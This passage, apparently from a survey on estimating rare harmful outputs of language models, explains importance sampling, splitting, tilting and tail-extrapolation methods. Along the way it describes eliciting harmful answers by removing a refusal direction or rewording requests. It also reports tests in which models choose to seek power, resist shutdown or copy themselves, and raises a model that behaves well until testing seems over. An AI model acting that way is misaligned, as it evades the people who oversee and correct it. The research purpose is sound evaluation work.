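Eshra and colleagues report that changing the surrogate, which changes the prompts, moved estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest change in their tables is about 59-fold. In that case, Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own tokens and on 0.93% of those built from the tokens of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Estimates also depend on prompt length. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate fell from 1% with 20 fragments to 0.39% with 40 and 0.086% with 80.

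Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a controlled comparison of models, not as rates in real use. Estimating those rates would require deciding which prompt distribution is right.

They checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

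Other results suggest that the estimate from a single run can be far from the true value. A further experiment used higher length limits for four models. The estimated probability that an answer exceeds the limit rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768 for Qwen3-14B, and it also rose for Nemotron Nano 9B. If the prompt probabilities are fixed, the true probability cannot rise with the limit, because every answer longer than 32,768 tokens is also longer than 20,000. Sampling error could explain the increases, as could a new random draw of the formula that produces the prompts.

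Ties cause another error, which Eshra and colleagues acknowledge but do not correct. If 150 of 1,000 answers reach the threshold because many have the same length, the true factor for that stage is 0.15, but the calculation still uses 0.1. In one test with 100 numbers per prompt instead of 200, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens, so one stage made no progress. The table gives no probability for that test.

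### Harms with no halfway point

Answer length is an unusually convenient severity score, but even it warns of an approaching failure only up to a point. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the thresholds rose from 479 tokens to 992 and then jumped to 20,000. An answer that fails to stop tends to run to whatever limit the tester has set.

Many serious harms have no such scale. An agent usually either deletes a hospital's records or leaves them intact. If deletion scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the chance of deletion is one in a million per run, there is a 99.9% chance that the first 1,000 runs all score 0. Any choice of the "worst" 100 is then arbitrary, so the second stage starts no closer to failure than the first, and the method is no better than direct sampling.

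A tester can look for a substitute score to estimate how close a run is to the harm, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 100 or the number of steps an agent has taken towards deleting something. The score helps only if runs with higher scores are more likely to lead to the harm. A refund agent that becomes ruder may be no closer to paying out money wrongly, and keeping its rudest runs would then lead the search away from the failures.

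Evaluators can sometimes use a model's internal numbers to measure partial progress toward a failure when none is visible in its text. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used multilevel splitting to estimate how often a small model would choose a particular next token. Their severity score was the gap between that token's internal score and the highest score of any other token, which measured how close the model came to choosing it. They tested probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but only for single tokens and for models with at most four layers. A harmful plan that unfolds over hundreds of steps has no single token to score, and sequential sampling of a model's text requires other tools.

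### Learning how close a run came

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, tried to learn the severity score from examples. A neural network turns each case into a point so that known failures and normal cases lie in different regions. A simple formula, which they call a ruler, then measures how close any new point is to the failures. One ruler measures how far the point lies along the line from the centre of the normal cases to the centre of the failures. Ordinary subset simulation can use this number as its severity score.

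They tested the method on a program that recognises handwritten digits, counting a failure whenever a random disturbance to the image changed the program's answer. Testing a million disturbances on each of 100 images gave an average failure rate of 4.03 in 1,000. The five best rulers gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000. Subset simulation with a score and settings from an earlier tool gave 9.6 in 1,000, and its average error was 400 to 500 times as large as those of the five rulers. Wang and colleagues found that the earlier tool used too loose a threshold for counting failures, which explains part of the difference.

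Using the learned scores reduced the number of queries per image modestly, from a million with direct sampling to between 660,000 and 715,000. At a failure rate of 4 in 1,000, direct sampling needs only about 25,000 queries for a relative error of 10%. The experiment therefore shows that a learned score can be accurate, but not that it makes measuring much rarer failures practical.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on overestimates, under an assumption about the estimates at each stage. With 95% confidence, the final estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability of the event that the distance measure defines. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are more worrying when the failure is dangerous. A larger sample also does not correct for a poor distance measure. In their study of language models, a measure that had worked well on digits gave estimates about 30% too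 low, whether they used 20,000 samples or 500,000.

The method also needs labelled failures to learn from, and none exist for a harm that nobody has yet observed. Developers could take failures from weaker versions of a model, as Uesato and colleagues did with the standing figure, or deliberately provoke some. The method would then measure closeness to those failures, which might differ from the ones that occur in use.

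No one has proved, either, that a language model's internal state changes gradually before a rare harmful action. If the state looks ordinary until the step at which the model acts, a ruler can't measure progress toward the action, no matter how many examples it was built from.

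## Estimating rare outputs of language models

To use importance sampling, a tester must know how probable each case is. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer to a given prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

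For a single prompt, the model's own probabilities are the reference distribution, so testers don't have to estimate it from recordings, as traffic engineers do. They can draw answers from an altered copy of the model and compute each answer's importance weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 9,999 times out of 10,000. The remaining answers begin with "Sure", and half of them are harmful, so the failure probability is 5 in 100,000. An altered copy begins with "Sure" half of the time and then continues exactly as the original would. Each answer that begins with "Sure" is weighted by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the copy writes 1,000 answers, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000,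 or 5 in 100,000. The relative error is about 5%. Sampling the original directly would take nearly 7 million answers to reach the same relative error.

Savings in practice are far smaller, because a real copy differs from the original at many tokens and all those differences multiply.

### Rare single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple form of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a small model would produce one particular token next when given a random prompt. The model always chose its most probable token, so the only randomness came from the prompts. The eight prompt distributions included random hexadecimal digits, jumbled pieces of computer code and random English words.

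"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods on models with one, two and four layers. For each input distribution, it used 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would have missed even the most common targets about half the time.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first treats each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to calculate how much each token at that position raises the target's score on average, then draws the helpful tokens more often. This fails if the effect depends on a combination of tokens, for example if the target becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same. The second method scores whole prompts. It starts from one prompt and keeps changing single tokens at random, favouring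 changes that raise the target's score.

Both methods give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one prompt that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find one. It records the model's activations on ordinary random prompts, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would produce the target.

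Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each set of internal numbers into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand prompts then give a million combinations, some of which may reach the target region even if no real prompt did. The estimate assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton choose the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, in which case the estimate is wrong.

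Importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than fitting a simple normal curve. Of the two importance sampling methods, the position-by-position one did better on the smaller models and the whole-prompt one on the larger models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the study took place, still considers activation extrapolation more promising for the worst cases. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a scrambled number that nobody can predict without computing it. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that behaves well until it sees a sign that testing is over could pose the same difficulty, since a search might never find the sign.

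The experiment is very different from situations where a model could cause real harm. Developers could block a single dangerous token with a filter, and random strings of tokens don't resemble users' requests. ARC notes that the outputs people worry about probably involve long texts or a series of actions.

### Drawing 10,000 answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues studied whole answers. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any of the tricks people use to get round safeguards. Each model answered every request once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and then 10,000 times by random sampling. A small language model trained for the purpose judged which answers were harmful.

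| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful, not the chance that any one answer is harmful. This share would keep rising with more answers.

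The judge also checked 10,000 answers to each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Its false alarm rate on Olmo-3-7B must have been lower, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests, but false alarms could account for part of every figure in the last column.

With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request the order had reversed. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and another fails rarely on many. Suppose model A gives harmful answers 10% of the time on 5% of requests, and model B does so 0.1% of the time on 60% of requests. If people make each request once, A gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of requests and B to 0.06%, so B is safer for these users.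 If they make each request 10,000 times, A gives at least one harmful answer to 5% of requests and B to 60%, so A is safer against someone who keeps trying.

### A less safe copy as the proposal

Counting harmful answers this way required sampling over 15 million answers, so Angell and colleagues developed an importance sampling method that needs fewer. The method samples from a proposal model, which is a copy of the original that refuses less often. To make the copy, they compare the original model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it while the copy generates answers.

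Removing more of it produces more harmful answers, but also answers that the original model would almost never generate, which makes the importance weights erratic. Two other settings keep the copy close to the original. One blends the two models' probabilities at every token. With the other, the copy generates only the opening of the answer and the original generates the rest, so every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight. The cross-entropy method chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests, and the resulting copy is used for all of them.

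Angell and colleagues checked the method by comparing estimates from 1,000 of the copy's answers with direct counts from 10,000 of the original's. The two agreed for most requests. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

At that level the check is weak, because 10,000 direct answers contain only one harmful answer on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. If the true probability is one in 100,000, a request is left out about nine times in ten. When it is included, the direct estimate is one in 10,000 or more, at least ten times too high. The comparison therefore can't show whether the method is accurate for probabilities well below one in 10,000.

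The method also worked for two faults that appear in answers to harmless questions, sycophancy and made-up facts. On 20 leading questions for each fault, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues used a method that needed less computation, so they could test many versions of the same request. They had xAI's Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. For another version of the same request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

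Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect but does not account for all of it. Sampling directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the question in general. If users chose at random among the 26 wordings of the Llama example, the worst one alone would bring the average probability to about 1%, some 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the risk from requests they have not tested.

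The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which companies usually keep private for their best models. Angell and colleagues tested only small models, four of them from 2024, without hidden reasoning and in single-exchange conversations. They propose extending the method to longer conversations with a simulated user by multiplying the importance weights across turns, but they did not try it.

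### Tilting towards rare texts

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) produce rare outputs more often without altering the model, by using a selection rule that favours unusual texts. They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, writes something very hard to read. Their score s(x) was a standard readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences.

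The method draws each text x with a probability proportional to

P(x) × exp(b × s(x))

where b sets the strength of the tilt. With b = 1, a text that scores 3 points higher becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the others. P(x) cancels out of the importance weight, leaving only the score and a constant. The method can estimate that constant from the samples. It therefore needs only finished texts, like the staged method of Eshra and colleagues, although the service that runs the model must be able to continue a partly written text.

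The software samples from the tilted distribution by cutting the current text at a random point, having the model write a new ending, and keeping or rejecting the result by a rule that favours higher scores. Dorman and colleagues repeated this millions of times at ten tilt strengths in each direction, then combined all the texts into one estimate of the original distribution.

The researchers compared the tilted method with direct sampling of 4.2 million stories from the same opening, which took about as many tokens. Direct sampling produced few or no stories in the tails, while the tilted method gave estimates for texts that were orders of magnitude rarer. Because direct sampling produced no texts that rare to count, the researchers checked the estimates by doubling the length of the runs. Some estimates in the tails changed by almost their full value, and the researchers conclude that those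 estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

The method also shows what the rare texts look like. Many of the hardest to read were one syllable repeated dozens of times, which the index treats as a very long word. Once the repetition had started, the model sometimes assigned quite high probability to its continuing. A developer who knew only the failure probability might have assumed the failures were prose written for adults.

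Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that a property that is almost always absent would first need a smoother substitute score, as in the staged methods.

### Guiding an answer as it is written

A tester can also intervene before an answer is finished. In sequential Monte Carlo, the software generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the promising ones and drop others. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo adds a learned function that rates how promising an unfinished answer is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models* (2024) proposed training such functions for properties that only the finished text has, such as toxicity. Training a good function is hard if the property is so rare that there are few examples to learn from.

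*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require training a guide. The method pauses generation at several points, sorts the unfinished answers into groups, and gives every group the same number of continuations. Early on, it groups answers by the model's internal numbers, which may already help predict how an answer will turn out. Later, it groups them by the judge's score of the text so far.

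For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look suspicious. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.001. The method copies the suspicious answers until there are 500 and reduces the other 990 to 500. Each suspicious answer now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/500, or about 0.002. If 25 of the suspicious answers and none of the ordinary ones end in harm, the estimated rate of harm is 25 × 0.00002, or 5 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 directly sampled answers would include an average of 0.5 harmful ones.

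The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method sorts the answers, because the original model writes every token. Poor sorting still makes the estimate unreliable, because one harmful answer among those that looked ordinary would count as much as 99 among the suspicious ones.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the method of Angell and colleagues. The first test was to estimate how often a small story model writes a toxic continuation of one opening. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. They then ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 stories per run.

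On average over the runs, the best versions of their method came within 1 to 4% of the reference, compared with 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for Angell's method. These differences mean little, because the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of 28%.

The spread between runs is more informative. For the most consistent version, it was 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability being estimated. Direct sampling with the same number of stories would have had a spread of about 2.9 in 100,000, so the new method needed roughly half as many samples to get the same spread. Angell's method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo did worse than direct sampling, with spreads of 3.7 and 4.3 in 100,000.

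The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. It compared five runs of 1,024 answers each with a reference from 10,000 directly sampled answers. The table shows how far the average of the five runs was from the reference. The last column gives the typical error calculated for five runs of the same size using direct sampling.

| Type of request | Reference probability | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble | Direct sampling (calculated) |
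|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 54% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble had the smallest error of the three methods in every row, but direct sampling would probably have done about as well or better, because none of these harms is rare enough to need a special method.

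The comparison may also be unfair to Angell and colleagues' method. In the version that Liu and colleagues ran, the copy gave harmful answers to disinformation requests 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original. A proposal can reduce the number of samples needed only if it makes failures more common, so this was probably far from the best version of the method.

Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. They first estimated the probability of stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same stories for lower thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the weighted ensemble's estimates differed from the reference by 1 to 14%. The other two methods' estimates were about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. Direct samples, however,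 are just as easy to reuse.

### Extrapolating from a less safe copy

Another recent method, logit path extrapolation, uses a less safe copy of the model but no importance weights. It blends the two models' scores for each possible next token, in proportions from all copy to all original. The tester measures the rate of compliance with a harmful request in blends where compliance is still common, then extends the trend to the original model. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% and then 0.1% as the original's share rises from 60% to 70% and 80%, the method predicts a rate of one in 100,000 for the original alone.

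Its developers tested it on Qwen3 4B, a small Alibaba model, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They then checked whether the model complied with each request at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method distinguished the requests that got a compliant answer from those that didn't as well as direct sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. It also outperformed importance sampling. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its predicted probabilities are accurate.

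The prediction is reliable only if the logarithm of the compliance rate follows a straight line all the way to the original model. The developers observed such lines in their tests but have not proved that the pattern holds elsewhere. The line could bend if the original model fails in a way that the copy rarely does. Blending in more of the copy would then make the copy's typical failures more common and reveal little about the original's.

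### Counting nines

Engineers describe very reliable systems by the number of nines in their success rate, so "five nines" means 99.999%. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to school mathematics. They wrote nine templates for word problems and varied the names and numbers in each, which gave about 100,000 problems per template. The reference distribution gives every problem the same probability. A model attempts each problem several times and fails if the majority vote is wrong.

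The failures were very unevenly spread. In one template about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values and draw them more often. They also drew between 10% and 50% of problems from the original distribution, so that no importance weight could exceed 10.

In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer problems than direct sampling for the same margin of error. The reduction was at most about 17-fold for every other combination of model and template, and less than 3-fold for many. It was generally larger when failures were rarer and when the majority vote included more attempts, because voting removes random errors and leaves the mistakes a model makes consistently.

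The results can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. Both rates correspond to three nines (at least 99.9% success). When a model made no mistakes in a million problems, Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million. That bound establishes five nines (at least 99.999%), but it comes from counting failures and finding none.

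The researchers could run the models on every problem and store the answers, so they knew the true rate and could check their estimates unusually thoroughly. They repeated each estimate 100 times and counted how often its 99% interval contained the true rate. But they report savings only for settings that passed this check, and a tester who didn't know the true rate could not tell which settings to trust.

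### Testing an estimate that is too small to count

All of these checks rely on a large direct sample, and even the largest available is too small to measure the rarest outputs precisely. Wu and Hilton's reference values came from about 4.3 billion random prompts. Parulekar and Liu point out that a token with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that sample, giving a standard error of 48%.

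Even with exact reference values, it isn't obvious how to score an estimate. If the true probability is one in a billion, squared error gives an estimate of zero the same score as an estimate of two in a billion, and a better score than an estimate of three in a billion. A method that always returned zero would therefore score very well.

Wu and Hilton used a measure that depends on ratios:

loss = truth/estimate − ln(truth/estimate) − 1

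An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice.

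They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and can be set to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. They also repeat Wu and Hilton's comparison without the adjustment and add their own multilevel splitting method, which works on the model's internal numbers.

When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the splitting method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat the splitting method because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer QLD for that reason, but an estimate that is too high by an unknown factor is little help in checking whether a repair worked.

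The errors of these methods vary too much between tokens to be explained by noise in the reference values. For the rarest tokens, the references are typically off by a factor of about 1.5, while the methods' errors varied between tokens by a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the model's internal numbers, whose tails didn't match the real ones. Running the sampler for longer would not have corrected this mismatch.

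For whole answers, estimates can be far below what direct sampling can check. The smallest non-zero estimate in the examples Angell and colleagues print is 5 in a trillion, for one request to Phi-4. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers to that request would show only that the probability is below 3 in 10,000, a bound 60 million times higher than the estimate. The estimate could be right, but the copy could also have missed the way Phi-4 is most likely to fail.

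A tester could check an estimation method by planting a failure whose probability is known. For example, a program could replace the model's reply with a marker whenever three chosen words appear in set places in a random prompt. If each word independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being there, the marker appears on average once in a billion prompts. A method that estimates either zero or one in a million fails the test. Passing shows that the method can find this kind of trigger, but natural failures may have other kinds.

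## Forecasting failures beyond the tested range

A developer who can test 1,000 queries but expects a million after release can try to predict the worst of the million from the worst of the 1,000. The developer measures how close the tested queries came to failing and extends the pattern to infer failures that nobody has observed. Importance sampling, by contrast, produces failures and counts them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous, and extrapolation avoids this. But the forecast is wrong if the pattern changes beyond the tested range.

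### The largest of many draws

Suppose one phone call in 10 lasts more than 10 minutes, one in 100 more than 20 minutes, and one in 1,000 more than 30 minutes. Each tenfold increase in the number of calls adds 10 minutes to the longest call, so the longest of a million calls should last about an hour.

Other patterns would give very different forecasts. If the three figures were 10, 20 and 40 minutes, doubling each time, the longest of a million calls would last more than five hours. If the phone company cut off every call at 35 minutes, the longest would last 35 minutes.

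Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, applies to independent draws from a single distribution. If the distribution of the largest draw, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, that shape must belong to one of three families: Gumbel (as in the first phone example), Fréchet (the second) or Weibull (the third). *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction for forecasters, compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which describes averages.

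In the Gumbel case, the tail is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share of draws above x) ≈ a·x + b

where a is negative. A statistician can therefore fit a line to the highest observations and extend it to values that nobody has seen. The theorem doesn't say how far into the tail the line starts, and the data may not show which family is right. *A critical review of probability of extreme rainfall* reports that Gumbel curves look adequate on short rainfall records, while long records show that they can seriously underestimate the largest storms.

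### From a query's risk to a forecast

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to language models in 2025. Each draw is a query, and its elicitation probability is the chance that an answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly get a harmless answer in a test, but it is 100,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour as a query at one in a billion.

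Since no probability can exceed 1, the highest ones would bunch up against that limit and bend the tail. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. The scores have no upper limit, and any forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of m test queries and convert it to a score.
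2. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score above each one from its rank, as i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points, with the logarithm of the share on one axis and the score on the other.
4. For n future queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

The result is the risk level that one in n queries exceeds, which serves as a forecast of the highest risk among n queries. The line also gives how often queries exceed any chosen risk level, and the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once.

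The researchers had no proof that the scores would follow the Gumbel pattern. They argued for it partly by analogy with language model training, where errors shrink predictably as computing power grows, and partly on the grounds that the extremes of many distributions follow this pattern.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 1,000. For simplicity, the line passes through these two points instead of ten.

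The scores are −2.44 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.51 for each tenfold increase in queries. The second column below extends this trend in a straight line. The third uses the same one-in-1,000 point but a 20% smaller rise of 0.41 per tenfold increase.

| Risk that one query exceeds in every | Rise of 0.51 | Rise of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 million | 22% | 13% |

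The forecasts for a million queries differ by less than a factor of two, but they differ much more for queries that fail more than half the time. The first line gives one such query in 32 million, or about 32 in a billion. The second gives one in 420 million, or only two or three in a billion.

A 20% error in the slope is easy to make. Even if the true tail were straight, the best possible estimate from ten points would typically be off by about a third.

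### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first studied misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information. The researchers tested two Claude models and the base models they were trained from. As a stand-in for harm, they usually measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute this without generating any answers.

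They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which is equivalent to fitting a normal curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

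| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: frequency of high-risk queries | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: frequency of high-risk prompts | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The log-normal fit does worse because ordinary queries determine most of its shape. The same problem occurs with human height. According to *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, height follows a normal curve only up to two or three standard deviations from the average. A normal curve fitted to everyone's height therefore underestimates how tall the tallest people are.

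An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, about a factor of 50. Anthropic's summary instead highlights forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Both figures can be right if most forecasts are fairly close and a few are very far off. The true risks ranged from nearly 1 down to about 10⁻⁴⁰, and mistaking one probability near the bottom of that range for another has no practical importance.

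The tail fit underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would do so half the time. However, the risk level that one query in n exceeds is slightly lower than the typical maximum of n queries, so even a perfect estimate of it would fall below the actual maximum 63% of the time. The tail fit therefore leaned further towards overestimates than the 50% benchmark suggests, and overestimating risk is the better error in a safety test.

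The second set of tests concerned misaligned choices. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no tested prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. The two methods did about equally well at forecasting averages over sets of ten questions. A choice between two written options may also be a poor predictor of what an agent would do.

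Jones and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries. Forecasting that far from a test of 1,000 queries would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, but they checked the method over only three.

### Replacing the stand-in with measured risk

The probability of one exact sentence excludes every other way of giving the same harmful information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 to 500 answers to each query and counting those with a keyword that indicated harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When the worst query's share of answers with the keyword was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

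These risks were much higher than most of those in the main test, because 100 answers are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. Sampling also biases the forecast when it is based on the ten highest estimates, since some of them will be high only by luck.

The importance sampling estimates of Angell and colleagues cover much rarer failures. From the estimated risks of 30% of their reworded requests, they predicted the worst risk among the rest. If F is the share of measured queries at or below a chosen risk, then

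chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it = 1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of the measured queries exceed the chosen level, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 63%. The predictions matched the measured risks well.

This replaces the stand-in but not the extrapolation, because the formula gives a probability of zero for any risk higher than the highest one measured and so can't forecast a worse query than those in the test. The task was also easy, since a random split would put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to improve the earlier forecasts, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same for theirs, but neither group tried this.

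### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum separated the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from the small number of points, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail falls off faster than the line and too low if it falls off more slowly. The third arises when the test lacks a rare kind of query that appears after release, which makes the forecast too low.

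One test of the method used real user messages that a public collection of chats marks as toxic. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no clear trend with model size.

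Those forecasts used only 44 test messages, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the range is based on the worst size for each model. In a related test on one small model, more data did not consistently improve the forecasts. Forecasts for ten times as many messages were too low on average with 1,000 test messages, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A possible reason is that the scores approach a ceiling as the number of messages grows, while the forecast line keeps rising.

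Rainfall forecasters have made a more serious error. Simple extreme value methods gave no particular cause for concern in Venezuela before December 1999, when more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day (Coles and Pericchi, 2003, *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*).

Schwarzer and Niekum address forecasting failures by training the language model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test group and a large deployment group, and penalise the model for the error in the forecast from one to the other. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. However, the training can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. Without a safeguard, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

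On the real toxic messages, the first version of the training made the models answer even ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left the model usable and cut the squared error to about a third. Both versions need a training set that already contains the rare kinds of query that matter.

### Different queries and users who adapt

All of these forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke that assumption in the password game by fitting the line to the mildest type of attack and forecasting the results of stronger types. The average squared error rose more than fourfold, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. The way people use a model can change in the same way after its release.

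The forecasts also assume that users don't learn from earlier answers. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who write each query independently, but a real attacker can reword a request that almost worked. The number of independent queries then no longer determines the risk. In the invented example, the riskiest of a million queries has a 22% chance of success. Someone who finds it and sends it five times has about a 70% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

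### A new kind of failure

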